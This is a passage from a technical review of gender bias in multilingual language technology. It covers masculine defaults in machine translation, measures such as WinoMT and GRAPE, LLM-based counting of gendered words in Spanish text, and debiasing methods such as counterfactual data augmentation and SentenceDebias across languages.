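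The gender of other nouns in the sentence might also matter. In Polish, "I vacuumed the floor" is *Odkurzyłem podłogę* for a man and *Odkurzyłam podłogę* for a woman, and *podłoga* ("floor") is feminine. If the feminine noun makes the feminine verb slightly more likely, grammar adds to the apparent link between women and housework. This effect would cancel out in the rankings only if feminine nouns were equally common in the sentences for every stereotype.

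Xiao and Li don't test any of this, and they criticize EuroGEST only briefly, in their review of earlier work. Calculating the rankings separately for gendered and neutral sentences in each language would be a direct check. If beauty stayed near the feminine end and leadership near the masculine end in both sets, the labels could not explain the main result.

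## Masculine forms in translation and generated text

Rowe and colleagues estimated each model's default masculine rate so they could control for it when looking for stereotypes. In translation, the default matters in itself because it often determines whether a person is presented to readers as a man or a woman.

### The doctor's missing gender

The English sentence "The doctor finished the shift" doesn't specify the doctor's gender. In Spanish it becomes *El médico terminó el turno* for a man and *La médica terminó el turno* for a woman. The German equivalents are *Der Arzt beendete die Schicht* and *Die Ärztin beendete die Schicht*. In both languages, only the article and noun for the doctor change with gender.

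Human translators can look for a person's gender elsewhere in the text, but sometimes they have to guess too. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) mentions the cook in Daphne du Maurier's *Rebecca*, whose gender the novel never states. Translators into five gendered languages made the cook either a man or a woman.

Translation programs mostly choose masculine forms. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested TowerPlus, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, on English sentences that give no clue to a person's gender. The model used masculine forms 92.8% of the time in Spanish and 89.4% in German.

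A program may produce *el médico* rather than *la médica* for at least three reasons. The masculine form may be more frequent in its training text. The program may have learned the masculine generic, the use of masculine forms when a person's gender is unknown. Or it may associate doctors with men. These reasons overlap, since *el médico* is frequent partly because writers use it generically and partly because they write more about male doctors.

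A count of masculine words can't distinguish between these reasons, because all three predict *el médico*. Other occupations are more informative:

| If the only cause were | Doctor | Job without a stereotype | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The masculine generic | Masculine | Masculine | Masculine |
| Stereotype | Masculine | Mixed | Feminine |
| Frequency | Masculine | Whichever form is commoner | Feminine |

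Frequency is the hardest to isolate because its effects can look like those of either of the others. A researcher would need to know how often each form occurs in the training text, which companies rarely publish.

### How readers understand masculine generics

*Male Bias in Generic Statements* (Harris, 2023) gives "A doctor must go to medical school" as an example of a statement about people whose gender is irrelevant or unknown. German speakers traditionally use the masculine *Arzt* in such statements. But "The doctor finished the shift" is about one particular person. If German speakers knew this doctor was a woman, they would normally write *die Ärztin*, so *der Arzt* suggests a man more strongly here than in a statement about doctors in general.

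Psychologists have tested whether readers take the generic use as neutral. *Generically Intended, but Specifically Interpreted* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in French, German and English. Participants read a sentence about a group of people, such as social workers walking through a station, and then judged whether a second sentence, which mentioned women or men in the group, was a sensible continuation. The 36 nouns for the groups included job titles that people associate with women (beauticians), with men (mechanics) and with neither (musicians). The French and German nouns were masculine plurals, which are supposed to include women.

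The English speakers' answers followed the stereotypes, but the French and German speakers accepted men more readily than women whatever the job, even for beauticians. Stereotypes alone can't explain that result, because the English nouns named the same jobs. Each language had different participants, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it is good evidence that masculine plurals make readers think of men.

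Readers also think of men when the grammar isn't masculine. In one riddle, a man dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's injured son, saying "This boy is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Harris cites studies in which English and German speakers mostly suggested men instead, including a stepfather, a priest and the father's ghost. The English word *surgeon* has no grammatical gender, and the German version of the riddle uses *Koryphäe* ("luminary"), a feminine noun.

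### A grammatical default or a harm

Some argue that the masculine is the default in these languages and that using it shows no bias. The Spanish Academy, which publishes the standard grammar and dictionary of Spanish, defends masculine generics as functional. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that French speakers mostly use masculine forms as gender-neutral, even for jobs that have a feminine form. On this view, a program that writes *el médico* follows ordinary usage and implies nothing about who becomes a doctor.

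The opposing position is that the default does harm whatever the reason for it. Savoldi and colleagues call a translation model biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguish three harms:

- Under-representation makes a group less visible, as when most of the women in a text become men in translation.
- Stereotyping spreads generalisations about a group, for instance by reserving feminine forms for less prestigious jobs.
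- Lower quality of service costs some users more work. A woman who translates her biography has to correct masculine forms that would be right for a man.

A masculine default can cause the first and third of these harms even if the program has no stereotypes about occupations. Savoldi and colleagues also distinguish bias that exists in society before anyone builds a system, bias that comes from technical decisions about data and model design, and bias that arises only when people use the system. As an example of the first kind, women speak 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates that many translation programs learn from.

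The two positions are partly about different questions. Grammar can explain why a program produced *el médico*, while the argument about harm concerns the effects on readers and users. The reader experiment counts against the claim that masculine generics are neutral in effect. The grammatical defence also works better for *los médicos*, a whole staff of doctors, than for one particular doctor. It also requires the program to use the masculine consistently, so a nurse of unknown gender should be *el enfermero*.

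### WinoMT and sentences with a clue

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the first large multilingual test of gender bias in translation. It has 3,888 English sentences for translation into eight gendered languages. Of these, 1,826 are about men, 1,822 are about women and 240 are neutral. A typical sentence mentions two people by occupation and uses a pronoun that shows the gender of one of them. If a doctor asks a nurse to help "her", the doctor is a woman, and a program that translates the doctor as a man has changed the meaning.

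After translation, a second program finds the word for the person and identifies its gender. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020) describes the three scores. Accuracy is the percentage of people translated with the correct gender. Δ*G* is the difference in performance between sentences about men and those about women. Δ*S* is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit an occupation's stereotype and those that contradict it.

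The last two scores can distinguish a masculine default from stereotyping. Suppose men make up half of the people in the stereotyped sentences and half in the counter-stereotyped ones. A program that always used the masculine would get every man right and every woman wrong, so Δ*G* would be large, but it would be 50% accurate on both sets, so Δ*S* would be zero. A program that only followed stereotypes would have a large Δ*S* and a Δ*G* of zero. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) extended the test to Czech and Polish.

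Almost every WinoMT sentence has a correct answer, so the test mainly measures whether a program uses a clue to gender, not what it does without one. Manna and colleagues therefore reorganised the sentences into 1,582 pairs that differ only in "he" or "she", and made a version of each with "they" or a similar neutral word. A program gets credit for a pair only if it translates both sentences with the right gender, so a program that always used the masculine would score zero.

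The general-purpose model Gemma 2 solved 20.4% of the pairs in Spanish and 23.9% in German. TowerPlus, which is Gemma 2 with extra training for translation, solved 87.0% and 79.9%. But when there was no clue to the person's gender, TowerPlus used the masculine even more often than Gemma 2 did (92.8% against 87.4% in Spanish). The extra training made the model better at using clues that a person is a woman, but didn't weaken its masculine default.

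Gemma 2 did better on pairs about jobs held mostly by women, which made up 87% of the Spanish pairs it solved. One would expect this from a masculine default combined with stereotypes. The word "she" often led the model to use a feminine form for a nurse, but rarely for an engineer.

Manna and colleagues also switched off up to 20 of the attention heads (the components that carry information between words) that responded most to the pronoun. This disrupted the feminine articles in the translations but left the masculine ones largely unchanged. The models thus needed information from the pronoun to produce feminine forms and defaulted to the masculine without it. All the models tested have 7 or 9 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may work differently.

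### Occupations without a clue

*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) studies sentences that give no clue to a person's gender. In one example from Google Translate, six people enter a bar, and the Greek translation makes the doctor, the CEO and the plumber men and the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner women. No single choice is wrong, since the English allows either gender, but together the choices follow gender stereotypes about jobs.

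To measure such patterns, researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write English texts that mention people in 436 groups of occupations without revealing their gender. Experts in gender studies, social policy and sociology discarded unsuitable texts, which left 9,805, or about 22 per group. Six systems translated these into French and Greek. Claude then identified the gender of each occupation in the translations. In a separate check, it was at least 98% accurate at this task.

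Their measure, GRAPE, compares the share of masculine forms $p_m$ with a reference share:

$$\text{GRAPE}_m=\frac{p_m-p_m^{\text{ref}}}{p_m^{\text{ref}}}$$

One reference is parity (50%), with which a score of 0 means equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms and 1 means only masculine forms. The other is the share of men in the occupation, according to labour surveys in France and Greece. The score excludes translations that kept the gender open, which were fewer than 15% on average.

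Google Translate scored 0.92 against parity in French, so 96% of its gendered forms were masculine. The lowest share in French was 83%, from a version of Meta's translation model NLLB. To see whether stereotypes also played a part, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues grouped the occupations by ratings of how masculine or feminine people considered them. Converted from GRAPE scores into percentages, the shares of masculine forms in French were:

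| System | Male-typed jobs | Neutral jobs | Female-typed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 98.0% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 97.5% | 93.0% | 38.5% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 97.5% | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| M2M100 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 71.0% |
| NLLB-600M | 98.0% | 97.0% | 53.5% |
| NLLB-1.3B | 89.5% | 83.5% | 40.5% |

The middle column is evidence of a masculine default, because stereotypes alone would give a mixture of masculine and feminine forms for neutral jobs. In the last column, the masculine share falls by a quarter or more for jobs that people associate with women, so the default isn't the whole explanation, and the systems don't treat the masculine as a neutral form for everyone. The table can't show whether the fall comes from stereotypes or from the frequency of words like *infirmière* ("nurse"). The ratings date from 1975, so some jobs may now belong in another column.

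Few occupation groups had a real mixture of genders, so a share near 50% usually doesn't mean balance. On average, the systems gave the same gender to 293 of the 436 groups every time, and only about 30 were really mixed. Midwives and nurses were mostly women in translation. In most systems' French, specialised and administrative secretaries were men more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of these secretaries in France are women. Across occupations, the translations matched the stereotype ratings slightly better than they matched employment figures. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, had found the same for Google Translate from Hungarian into English.

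Both reference points in GRAPE are based on the assumption that a masculine word refers to a man. A defender of the masculine generic would reject that assumption, but would then have to explain why the systems use the generic for secretaries and not for midwives.

### Translation from and into Basque

Basque has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she", so translating a WinoMT sentence into Basque removes the clue to the person's gender. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, used this to build a test set of occupations with ambiguous gender. They had GPT-4o translate the English sentences, corrected the results by hand and adapted details such as currencies and emergency numbers. Pairs that had differed only in the pronoun became identical, and removing the duplicates left 1,827 sentences. Fifteen systems, including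 GPT-5 and Google Translate, translated these into Spanish or French.

All of them favoured masculine forms. The highest GRAPE score was for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women in the Basque Country. Averaged over the systems, it was 23.4 in Spanish, compared with 12.4 for tailors, 92.7% of whom are women. This makes the bias for housekeepers look nearly twice as strong, but the difference comes from the formula. Only 3.5% of housekeepers are men, and dividing by such a small number produces a huge score. Working backwards, about 85% of the housekeepers and 98% of the tailors were masculine in Spanish, so the systems actually used the masculine more often for tailors. (The Spanish score for cashiers, 6.9, exceeds the maximum of about 6.6 that the formula allows, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.)

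Murillo and colleagues also compared each system's choices with employment figures. GPT-5 had the highest correlation in Spanish, at 0.49. In French, a version of NLLB scored 0.43 and GPT-5 scored 0.42. A correlation shows whether a system uses more feminine forms for jobs with more women, but not how often it uses them overall. A system could make 95% of doctors and 85% of housekeepers masculine and still correlate well with the employment figures. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine.

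In the other direction, translation into Basque can't produce a masculine default, so any bias has to appear in another way. Murillo and colleagues took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each, and compared the quality of the Basque translations. Most differences were small. By their count, 5 of 60 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 3. Two of the five favoured the feminine versions.

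Some systems did better on Spanish sentences with masculine generics, such as *los parisinos* ("Parisians"), than on their feminine versions. Because *las parisinas* means only Parisian women, the feminine versions change what the sentences are about and are probably less common, so the comparison doesn't test gender alone.

A masculine skew can also appear when the target language has no grammatical gender. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) reports that four commercial programs used female pronouns only 1% to 5% of the time when translating sentences about occupations into English from Turkish, which also lacks grammatical gender. English job titles have no masculine form to use as a default, although English writers long used "he" generically.

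### Words for women and men in Spanish text

If frequency is part of the cause, masculine forms should outnumber feminine ones in the text that models learn from. In English, researchers can check this by counting words such as *he*, *man*, *she* and *woman*. A similar list in Spanish would miss most of the evidence, because nearly every noun for a person carries gender. Counting all masculine and feminine nouns would instead include too much, such as the words for cars and tables.

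*Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo to label each noun and pronoun in a sentence by whether it refers to a person and whether it is masculine or feminine. In *El presidente está en la reunión* ("The president is in the meeting"), *presidente* counts as a masculine reference to a person, while *reunión* is not counted because it is a feminine noun for a thing. The method then calculates the ratio of masculine to feminine words for people. On 100 Spanish sentences that people had labelled, the model reached an F-score of 90%, a measure that accounts for both missed words and false alarms.

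Derner and colleagues applied the method to two samples of 1,000 sentences from each of four Spanish collections. The ratio of masculine to feminine words for people ranged from 3.9 to 1 in Europarl to 6.0 to 1 in a set of news articles, so about 14% to 20% of these words were feminine. In official documents in Valencian, a language closely related to Spanish, the ratio was between 2.0 and 2.9 to 1.

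The Spanish sentences all had English counterparts, and the simpler word count gave much lower ratios for the English. In one collection of web pages, English had 1.07 masculine words for each feminine one, and Spanish had between 4.0 and 4.5. The sentences are translations of each other and should mention largely the same people, so most of the difference must come from how the languages express gender and how the two methods count. Derner and colleagues warn against comparing the ratios directly.

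One possible objection to the Spanish ratio is that it mixes up grammatical and social gender. The method avoids the crudest form of this mistake by leaving out nouns for things, but it classifies the remaining words by grammar alone, regardless of whether the people are women or men. In one of the prompt's worked examples, "my colleague Mr. Allan Hofmann" reminds the citizens of Madrid that they are people with rights. The model answer counts *colega*, *Sr.* and *Allan* as three masculine words, although they refer to one man. It counts *ciudadanos* ("citizens") as masculine and *personas* ("people") as feminine, although both refer to the same crowd. The resulting ratio is 4 to 1, for a sentence that mentions one man and a group whose gender makeup is unknown.

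Words like *persona*, whose grammatical gender is fixed, have little effect on the ratio of masculine to feminine words. They make up 5.8% of the words for people. In Derner and colleagues' published list, 258 of the 350 were feminine, so leaving them out would make the ratio more masculine.

Masculine plurals like *ciudadanos* ("citizens") and *los profesores* ("the teachers") matter more. Derner and colleagues deliberately count them as male, arguing that the convention itself makes women less visible and that guidelines now prefer *profesores y profesoras*. This is reasonable for measuring visibility, but it builds one side of the dispute over masculine generics into the measure. Suppose a text has 60 references to men, 20 to women and 20 to mixed groups in the masculine. The published method gives a male-to-female ratio of 4 to 1, while leaving out the mixed groups gives 3 to 1. Derner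 and colleagues don't report how many of the masculine words were generic, so the size of this effect in the real data is unknown.

The ratio is therefore good evidence that a model learning Spanish is trained on far more masculine than feminine words for people, but only weak evidence of how often the texts mention men. Derner and colleagues suggest that the ratio may be lower in Valencian because official documents follow more inclusive conventions. Writing *professors i professores*, for example, would lower the ratio even if no more of the teachers were women.

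### Text that models write

Derner and colleagues also tested whether the imbalance carries over from training text to a model's own writing. They gave three small language models a little extra training on 5,000 sentences of stories only about men, only about women, or about both equally, then had the models write short stories. Before the extra training, all three models used more masculine than feminine words for people. Training on stories about men raised the ratio of masculine to feminine words from 3.2 to 6.6 for Llama 3.1 8B in Valencian. Training on stories about women brought the models close to equal numbers, and training on the balanced stories had a weaker effect. The gender balance of the training text therefore influences the output, at least in small models and short stories.

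Grammar doesn't force a particular ratio of men to women on a model. *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) applied a similar method to stories by a range of models. Some wrote about women and men almost equally often, while others strongly favoured men, though they all worked with the same Czech and Slovenian grammar.

Avoiding masculine nouns may not be enough to change how a model continues a text. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy adapted an experiment on human readers to language models. They gave the models a phrase about people and checked the gender of the words the models later used for the same people. In English, these words mostly matched the gender of the original phrase, with some bias toward the masculine. In German,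 the masculine bias was much stronger and persisted with every gender-neutral wording they tried.

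## Removing bias with methods built for English

Researchers who find bias in a language other than English usually don't try to reduce it. Of the 106 papers that Gamboa and colleagues surveyed, 74 include no debiasing experiment, perhaps because many debiasing methods need data that exist mainly in English. When a method does lower the bias score in another language, the result can still mislead, because the method may leave most of the gender information in place or damage the model's grammar.

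### Zero scores in Italian

Gonen and colleagues applied the subtraction method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to Italian nouns for things. Before the subtraction, the average cosine similarity between nouns of the same gender was 0.057 higher than between nouns of different gender. For the English translations of the same pairs, the gap was 0.009, so grammar had apparently added 0.048. After the subtraction, every noun scored zero along the gender direction, *g*, but the Italian gap was still 0.049. The method had removed only 0.008 of the 0.048 apparently added by grammar, or 17%.

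The reason is that one direction contributes very little to the similarity of two nouns. For vectors of length 1, the cosine has two parts:

$$\vec{v}\cdot\vec{w}=(\vec{v}\cdot g)(\vec{w}\cdot g)+\vec{v}_{\perp}\cdot\vec{w}_{\perp}$$

Here $\vec{v}_{\perp}$ and $\vec{w}_{\perp}$ are what remains of the vectors after the subtraction, which removes only the first term. Suppose two nouns score 0.08 and −0.08, about as strong as *secolo* and *zuppa*. The product of their scores is about −0.006, so the subtraction makes this mixed-gender pair about 0.006 more similar. It makes a same-gender pair with equally strong scores about 0.006 less similar, so the gap shrinks by about 0.012, a quarter of what grammar added. The rest of grammar's effect is in the second term and comes from the many words, like *lunga* and *durata*, that agree with feminine nouns but have little to do with women.

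The weakness appears in English as well as Italian. In the same year, Gonen and Goldberg concluded from English vectors that such methods hide gender bias without removing it.

### Changing the words around a noun

Zhou, Shi and colleagues corrected finished vectors, as did Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan. Gonen and colleagues instead changed the text the program learns from. They altered only the context words, so the masculine and feminine forms of a word still got separate vectors. In one version they reduced every context word to its dictionary form. In another they kept number and tense but put all context words into the same gender, so that *viaggio* ("journey", masculine) appeared beside *lunga* and *durata*, just as *gita* ("trip", feminine) does.

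Both versions need a morphological analyser, a tool that lists each word's possible dictionary forms, gender and number. Gender kept leaking back in through its details:

- The analyser gave *delle* and *dei*, the feminine and masculine forms of "of the", different dictionary forms. Gonen and colleagues had to pair about 70 such words by hand.
- *Delle* has two masculine counterparts, *dei* and the less common *degli*. When the program always chose *degli*, that word became a new sign of a feminine noun. They had it choose the form closest in frequency to the original.
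- German *eine* ("a") is usually feminine, but the analyser also listed a rare masculine reading. The program therefore left *eine* unchanged when it converted the text to masculine.
- *Usato* and *usata* ("used") share two possible dictionary forms. If the program settled on a different one for each, the distinction survived. Picking one at random each time improved the Italian results for dictionary forms by 25%.

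The best version was feminine context words for Italian and dictionary forms for German:

| Gap between same-gender and mixed pairs | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| After neutralising the context | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| English translations | 0.009 | 0.043 |

This removes 92% of the excess over English in Italian and all of it in German, compared with 35% and 12% before the language-specific fixes. Gonen and colleagues picked the best version for each language using the same noun pairs, so the final figures may be slightly too high. But the vectors also improved in other ways. The nearest neighbours of *vaso* ("jar", masculine) now included the feminine nouns *ciotola* ("bowl") and *brocca* ("pitcher"), and agreement with human similarity ratings rose slightly in both languages.

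The experiment covers only nouns for things, whose gender has no social meaning. Using the same procedure on job titles would be risky because the hand-made list also converts *lui* ("he") to *lei* ("she"), which would remove evidence of whether writers call an engineer "he" or "she". McCurdy and Serbetçi's lemmatized subtitles had the same flaw.

### Swapping genders in Spanish

Counterfactual data augmentation also changes the training text, but to reduce social bias. For each sentence that mentions a gender, it adds a copy with the gender reversed. "He is an engineer" gets the partner "She is an engineer", so the model sees both equally often. In English, most of these swaps can be made with a list of word pairs such as *he* and *she*.

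A list is not enough in Spanish. Take *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled"). Replacing only the noun gives *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, a feminine noun with a masculine article and masculine adjectives. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that repairs the rest of the sentence in four steps:

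1. It analyses the sentence, finding each word's dictionary form, part of speech, gender and number, and the grammatical links between words. *El*, *ingeniero*, *alemán* and *experto* are masculine, while *es* and *muy* have no gender.
2. It changes the label of *ingeniero* from masculine to feminine.
3. It infers which other labels must change, in this case those of *el*, *alemán* and *experto*.
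4. It produces the matching word forms, which gives *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*.

The third step was the new one. It uses a Markov random field, a model that scores every possible set of labels **m** by multiplying scores for single words and for linked pairs:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{m})=\prod_{\text{words } i}\phi(m_i)\;\times\prod_{\text{links } i,j}\psi(m_i,m_j)$$

The first product covers single words, and the second covers linked pairs. The factor *ψ* depends on the two words' parts of speech and the type of link. It is high when the words' labels fit together, and the program learns it from about 14,000 annotated Spanish sentences. The factor *φ* discourages needless changes. It equals *α*, about 2.7, if a word keeps its old label and 1 if the label changes. Suppose *ψ* is 20 for a feminine article with a feminine noun and 1 for a masculine article with a feminine noun. Keeping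 *el* masculine then scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7, and making it feminine scores 1 × 20 = 20, so the article changes.

To check the program, native speakers converted 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. In Spanish, 93% of the program's label changes were correct, but it made only 74% of the changes that were needed. In Hebrew, the figures were 87% and 62%. These sentences averaged 37 words, so they were much harder than the one about the German engineer. In phrases like *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and writer"), the program could also make "engineer" feminine and leave "writer" masculine, because nothing in the model indicated that both words referred to the same person.

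### What the repair achieved

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian on Wikipedia sentences. One version used the original text, another added sentences with only the noun swapped, and a third added repaired sentences. The table gives the log-probabilities of three Spanish phrases for "the good engineer":

| Phrase | Original text | Noun swapped | Repaired sentences |
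|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

When trained on the original text, the model assigned the masculine phrase about 40 times the probability of the feminine one. Training on the repaired sentences reduced the ratio to about 7. Swapping only the noun didn't reduce it below the original level. (The paper gives a gap of 6.2 for that version, but its phrase scores differ by about 3.8.) The noun-only swap also made the ungrammatical phrase about twice as likely as the correct *El ingeniero bueno*, because the model had learned from ungrammatical sentences.

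Across the four languages, the repaired sentences reduced the measured gap by a factor of 2.5 on average, with factors ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. In every language but Hebrew, they harmed grammar less than the simple swap did, and sometimes improved it.

The grammar result is stronger than the bias result. The bias measure is the preference for masculine phrases over feminine ones, so it combines a general masculine default with any stereotype about engineers. Adding feminine copies of masculine sentences should lower this preference whichever of the two causes it.

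### Swapping without the repair

Later researchers have not always corrected the grammar of sentences after swapping gendered words. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tried four debiasing methods on Maltese, a gendered language with a Semitic core. Their swapping program used 193 word pairs and did not change verbs or adjectives. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% had grammatical errors.

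Even so, swapping got the best results of the four methods. The CrowS-Pairs score of BERTu, a Maltese model, fell from 55.4 to 49.2, close to the ideal of 50. The other model, mBERTu, went from 51.2 to 48.8. Galea and Borg count this as an improvement because they treat lower scores as better, but the model only moved from 1.2 above the ideal to 1.2 below it. The swaps concerned only gender, yet the scores appear to cover all nine kinds of bias in CrowS-Pairs, since English BERT starts at the same 60.5 that Nangia and colleagues reported for the whole test. Broken sentences evidently don't prevent a better score, but Galea and Borg lacked the resources to find out how else those sentences affected the models.

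Another of the four methods, GuiDebias, trains a model further on short sentences built to balance gender. It lowered English BERT's score from 60.5 to 53.1. BERTu's score stayed at about 55.5 with hand-checked Maltese sentences and rose to 57.8 with machine-translated ones.

Grammar alone may not explain every failure of swapping in a gendered language. *Multiple-Debias* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) swaps words from machine-translated lists and describes no repair of agreement. Its bias score is the distance from 50 on the gender part of a machine-translated CrowS-Pairs. For mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, swapping raised the score from 4.3 to 22.8 in Spanish and from 8.5 to 12.7 in German. For XLM-R, a similar model, the score fell from 8.6 to 0.3 in Spanish and from 7.4 to 1.4 in German. Spanish agreement is the same for both models, so it can't explain the opposite results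 by itself. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for much of the difference.

Liang and colleagues lowered average scores by combining swapped text in five languages with translated prompts that help a model recognise and suppress biased wording. The variant that worked best for mBERT reduced its average from 4.7 to 2.2, but reduced XLM-R's only from 7.0 to 5.7.

### Russian inflection and bias scores

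In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) translated 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai with Google Translate and tested six multilingual models. They concluded that gender bias was stronger in Russian than in the other languages, probably because Russian nouns, adjectives and verbs mark gender, as in *on govoril* ("he spoke") and *ona govorila* ("she spoke").

Their gender scores do not support this consistently:

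| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 52.6 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| XLM-R | 41.3 | 43.2 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| XGLM | 20.4 | 25.0 | 26.4 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 19.0 | 26.7 | 40.9 | 14.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 12.0 | 25.8 | 14.8 | 25.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 8.6 | 11.5 |

Russian has the highest score in only two of the six models, XGLM and Gemma 3, and the lowest in XLM-R. Thai, which has no grammatical gender, scores higher than Russian in three of them.

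Even a consistently high Russian score would not show that Russian grammar strengthens stereotypes. For each pair, Zhou and Lu take the absolute difference between the scores of the two sentences, then divide the average by a typical score for that model:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\lvert s_1-s_2\rvert}{W}$$

The bias score uses the absolute value of the difference, so it ignores which sentence the model prefers. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence by 3 points in one pair and the other sentence by 3 points in the next. It has no overall preference for stereotypes, but it gets the same score as a model that prefers the stereotyped sentence by 3 points both times. The score also counts any effect of the frequency or length of Russian verb forms as bias.

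A fairer check is to compare gender with other kinds of bias in the same language, since inflection should raise the gender score most. Relative to the average for nationality, race and religion, the gender score is higher in Russian than in English for Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, but lower for the other three models, so these results don't show a clear effect of grammar. A better experiment could compare sentences in the past tense with the same sentences in the present tense, where Russian verbs don't mark gender (*on govorit*, *ona govorit*). It would also have to record the direction of each preference.

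### English debiasing in five languages

Zhou and Lu also debiased XLM-R with English Wikipedia text and measured the effect in all five languages. Besides word swapping, they tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during extra training so that it relies less on fixed associations. The third method, SentenceDebias, extends the subtraction of Bolukbasi and colleagues from words to sentences. It places word pairs in sentences, finds the main direction along which the sentence vectors differ, and subtracts that direction from the model's last layer. The scores fell by these percentages:

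| Language | Word swapping | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7 | 9.6 | 22.4 |
| Chinese | 5.3 | 2.7 | 38.0 |
| Russian | 6.3 | 5.0 | 23.9 |
| Thai | 3.9 | 4.6 | 34.3 |
| Indonesian | 5.1 | 5.1 | 22.9 |

Word swapping loses at least half its effect outside English, while SentenceDebias works at least as well there. Zhou and Lu suggest that the languages share a bias direction inside the model. They may be right, but their score would also fall if subtracting this direction made the model less sensitive to differences of any kind. A model that gave every sentence the same probability would get a perfect score of zero. Zhou and Lu also don't split the results by type of bias, so the results don't show whether gender bias in Russian was harder to remove.

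### When the effect carries over

Earlier results in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2023) had also favoured SentenceDebias. The experiment used mBERT and small translated samples of CrowS-Pairs in English, French, German and Dutch. SentenceDebias reduced the score's distance from 50 by 13% on average across all combinations of debiasing and test language. English word swapping increased that distance from 11.1 to 12.6 in French and from 9.3 to 10.8 in German. Reusens and colleagues suspect that grammatical gender affected the French and German results. But the same swapping also increased the distance in English, the language it was made for, from 6.1 to 13.4.

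In a newer model, Aya Expanse 8B, SentenceDebias barely carried over at first. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, noticed that the model's sentence vectors cluster by language even when the sentences are translations of each other. A bias direction computed in English may then point the wrong way for French. They trained a second network on translated TED talks to map sentences with the same meaning to nearby points, and subtracted the English bias direction there. The distances from 50 were:

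| Language | Before | English direction, original space | English direction, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 16.9 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

The improvement appears in all three languages, but each sample has only 40 pairs. One pair counts for 2.5 points, so the French improvement is about three pairs per sample. The scores also average gender, race and religion, so they are weak evidence about grammatical gender.

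Bias removal learned from some languages can fail completely in another. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) describes a method that removes information about a group from a model's vectors, and reports a test on bias related to reputation, not gender. With mBERT, erasure learned from other languages left the gap between groups in Russian at 18 points. Erasure learned from Russian reduced the gap to 2.9 points, but accuracy on the main task fell from 70% to 58%.

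### Less bias, worse language

The broadest evidence on models that write text comes from Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández's *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024). They compared seven models in 20 languages and gave extra English training to the four that best stayed in the language of the prompt. Some of this training used 95,000 sentences altered to counter social biases, and some used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer a harmless answer over a harmful one.

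Much of the effect carried over to other languages. Training on the altered sentences lowered bias scores in nearly all cases on three non-English tests. Preference training against toxic text, such as insults and threats, reduced toxicity in every model, both in English and in other languages.

After training on the altered sentences, the models answered general-knowledge questions in other languages less well, produced less varied text and more often replied in the wrong language. For example, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with toxic text before the English training. Afterwards, its continuation was harmless but no longer in German. The two Aya models became less toxic without switching languages more often, though their text became less fluent.

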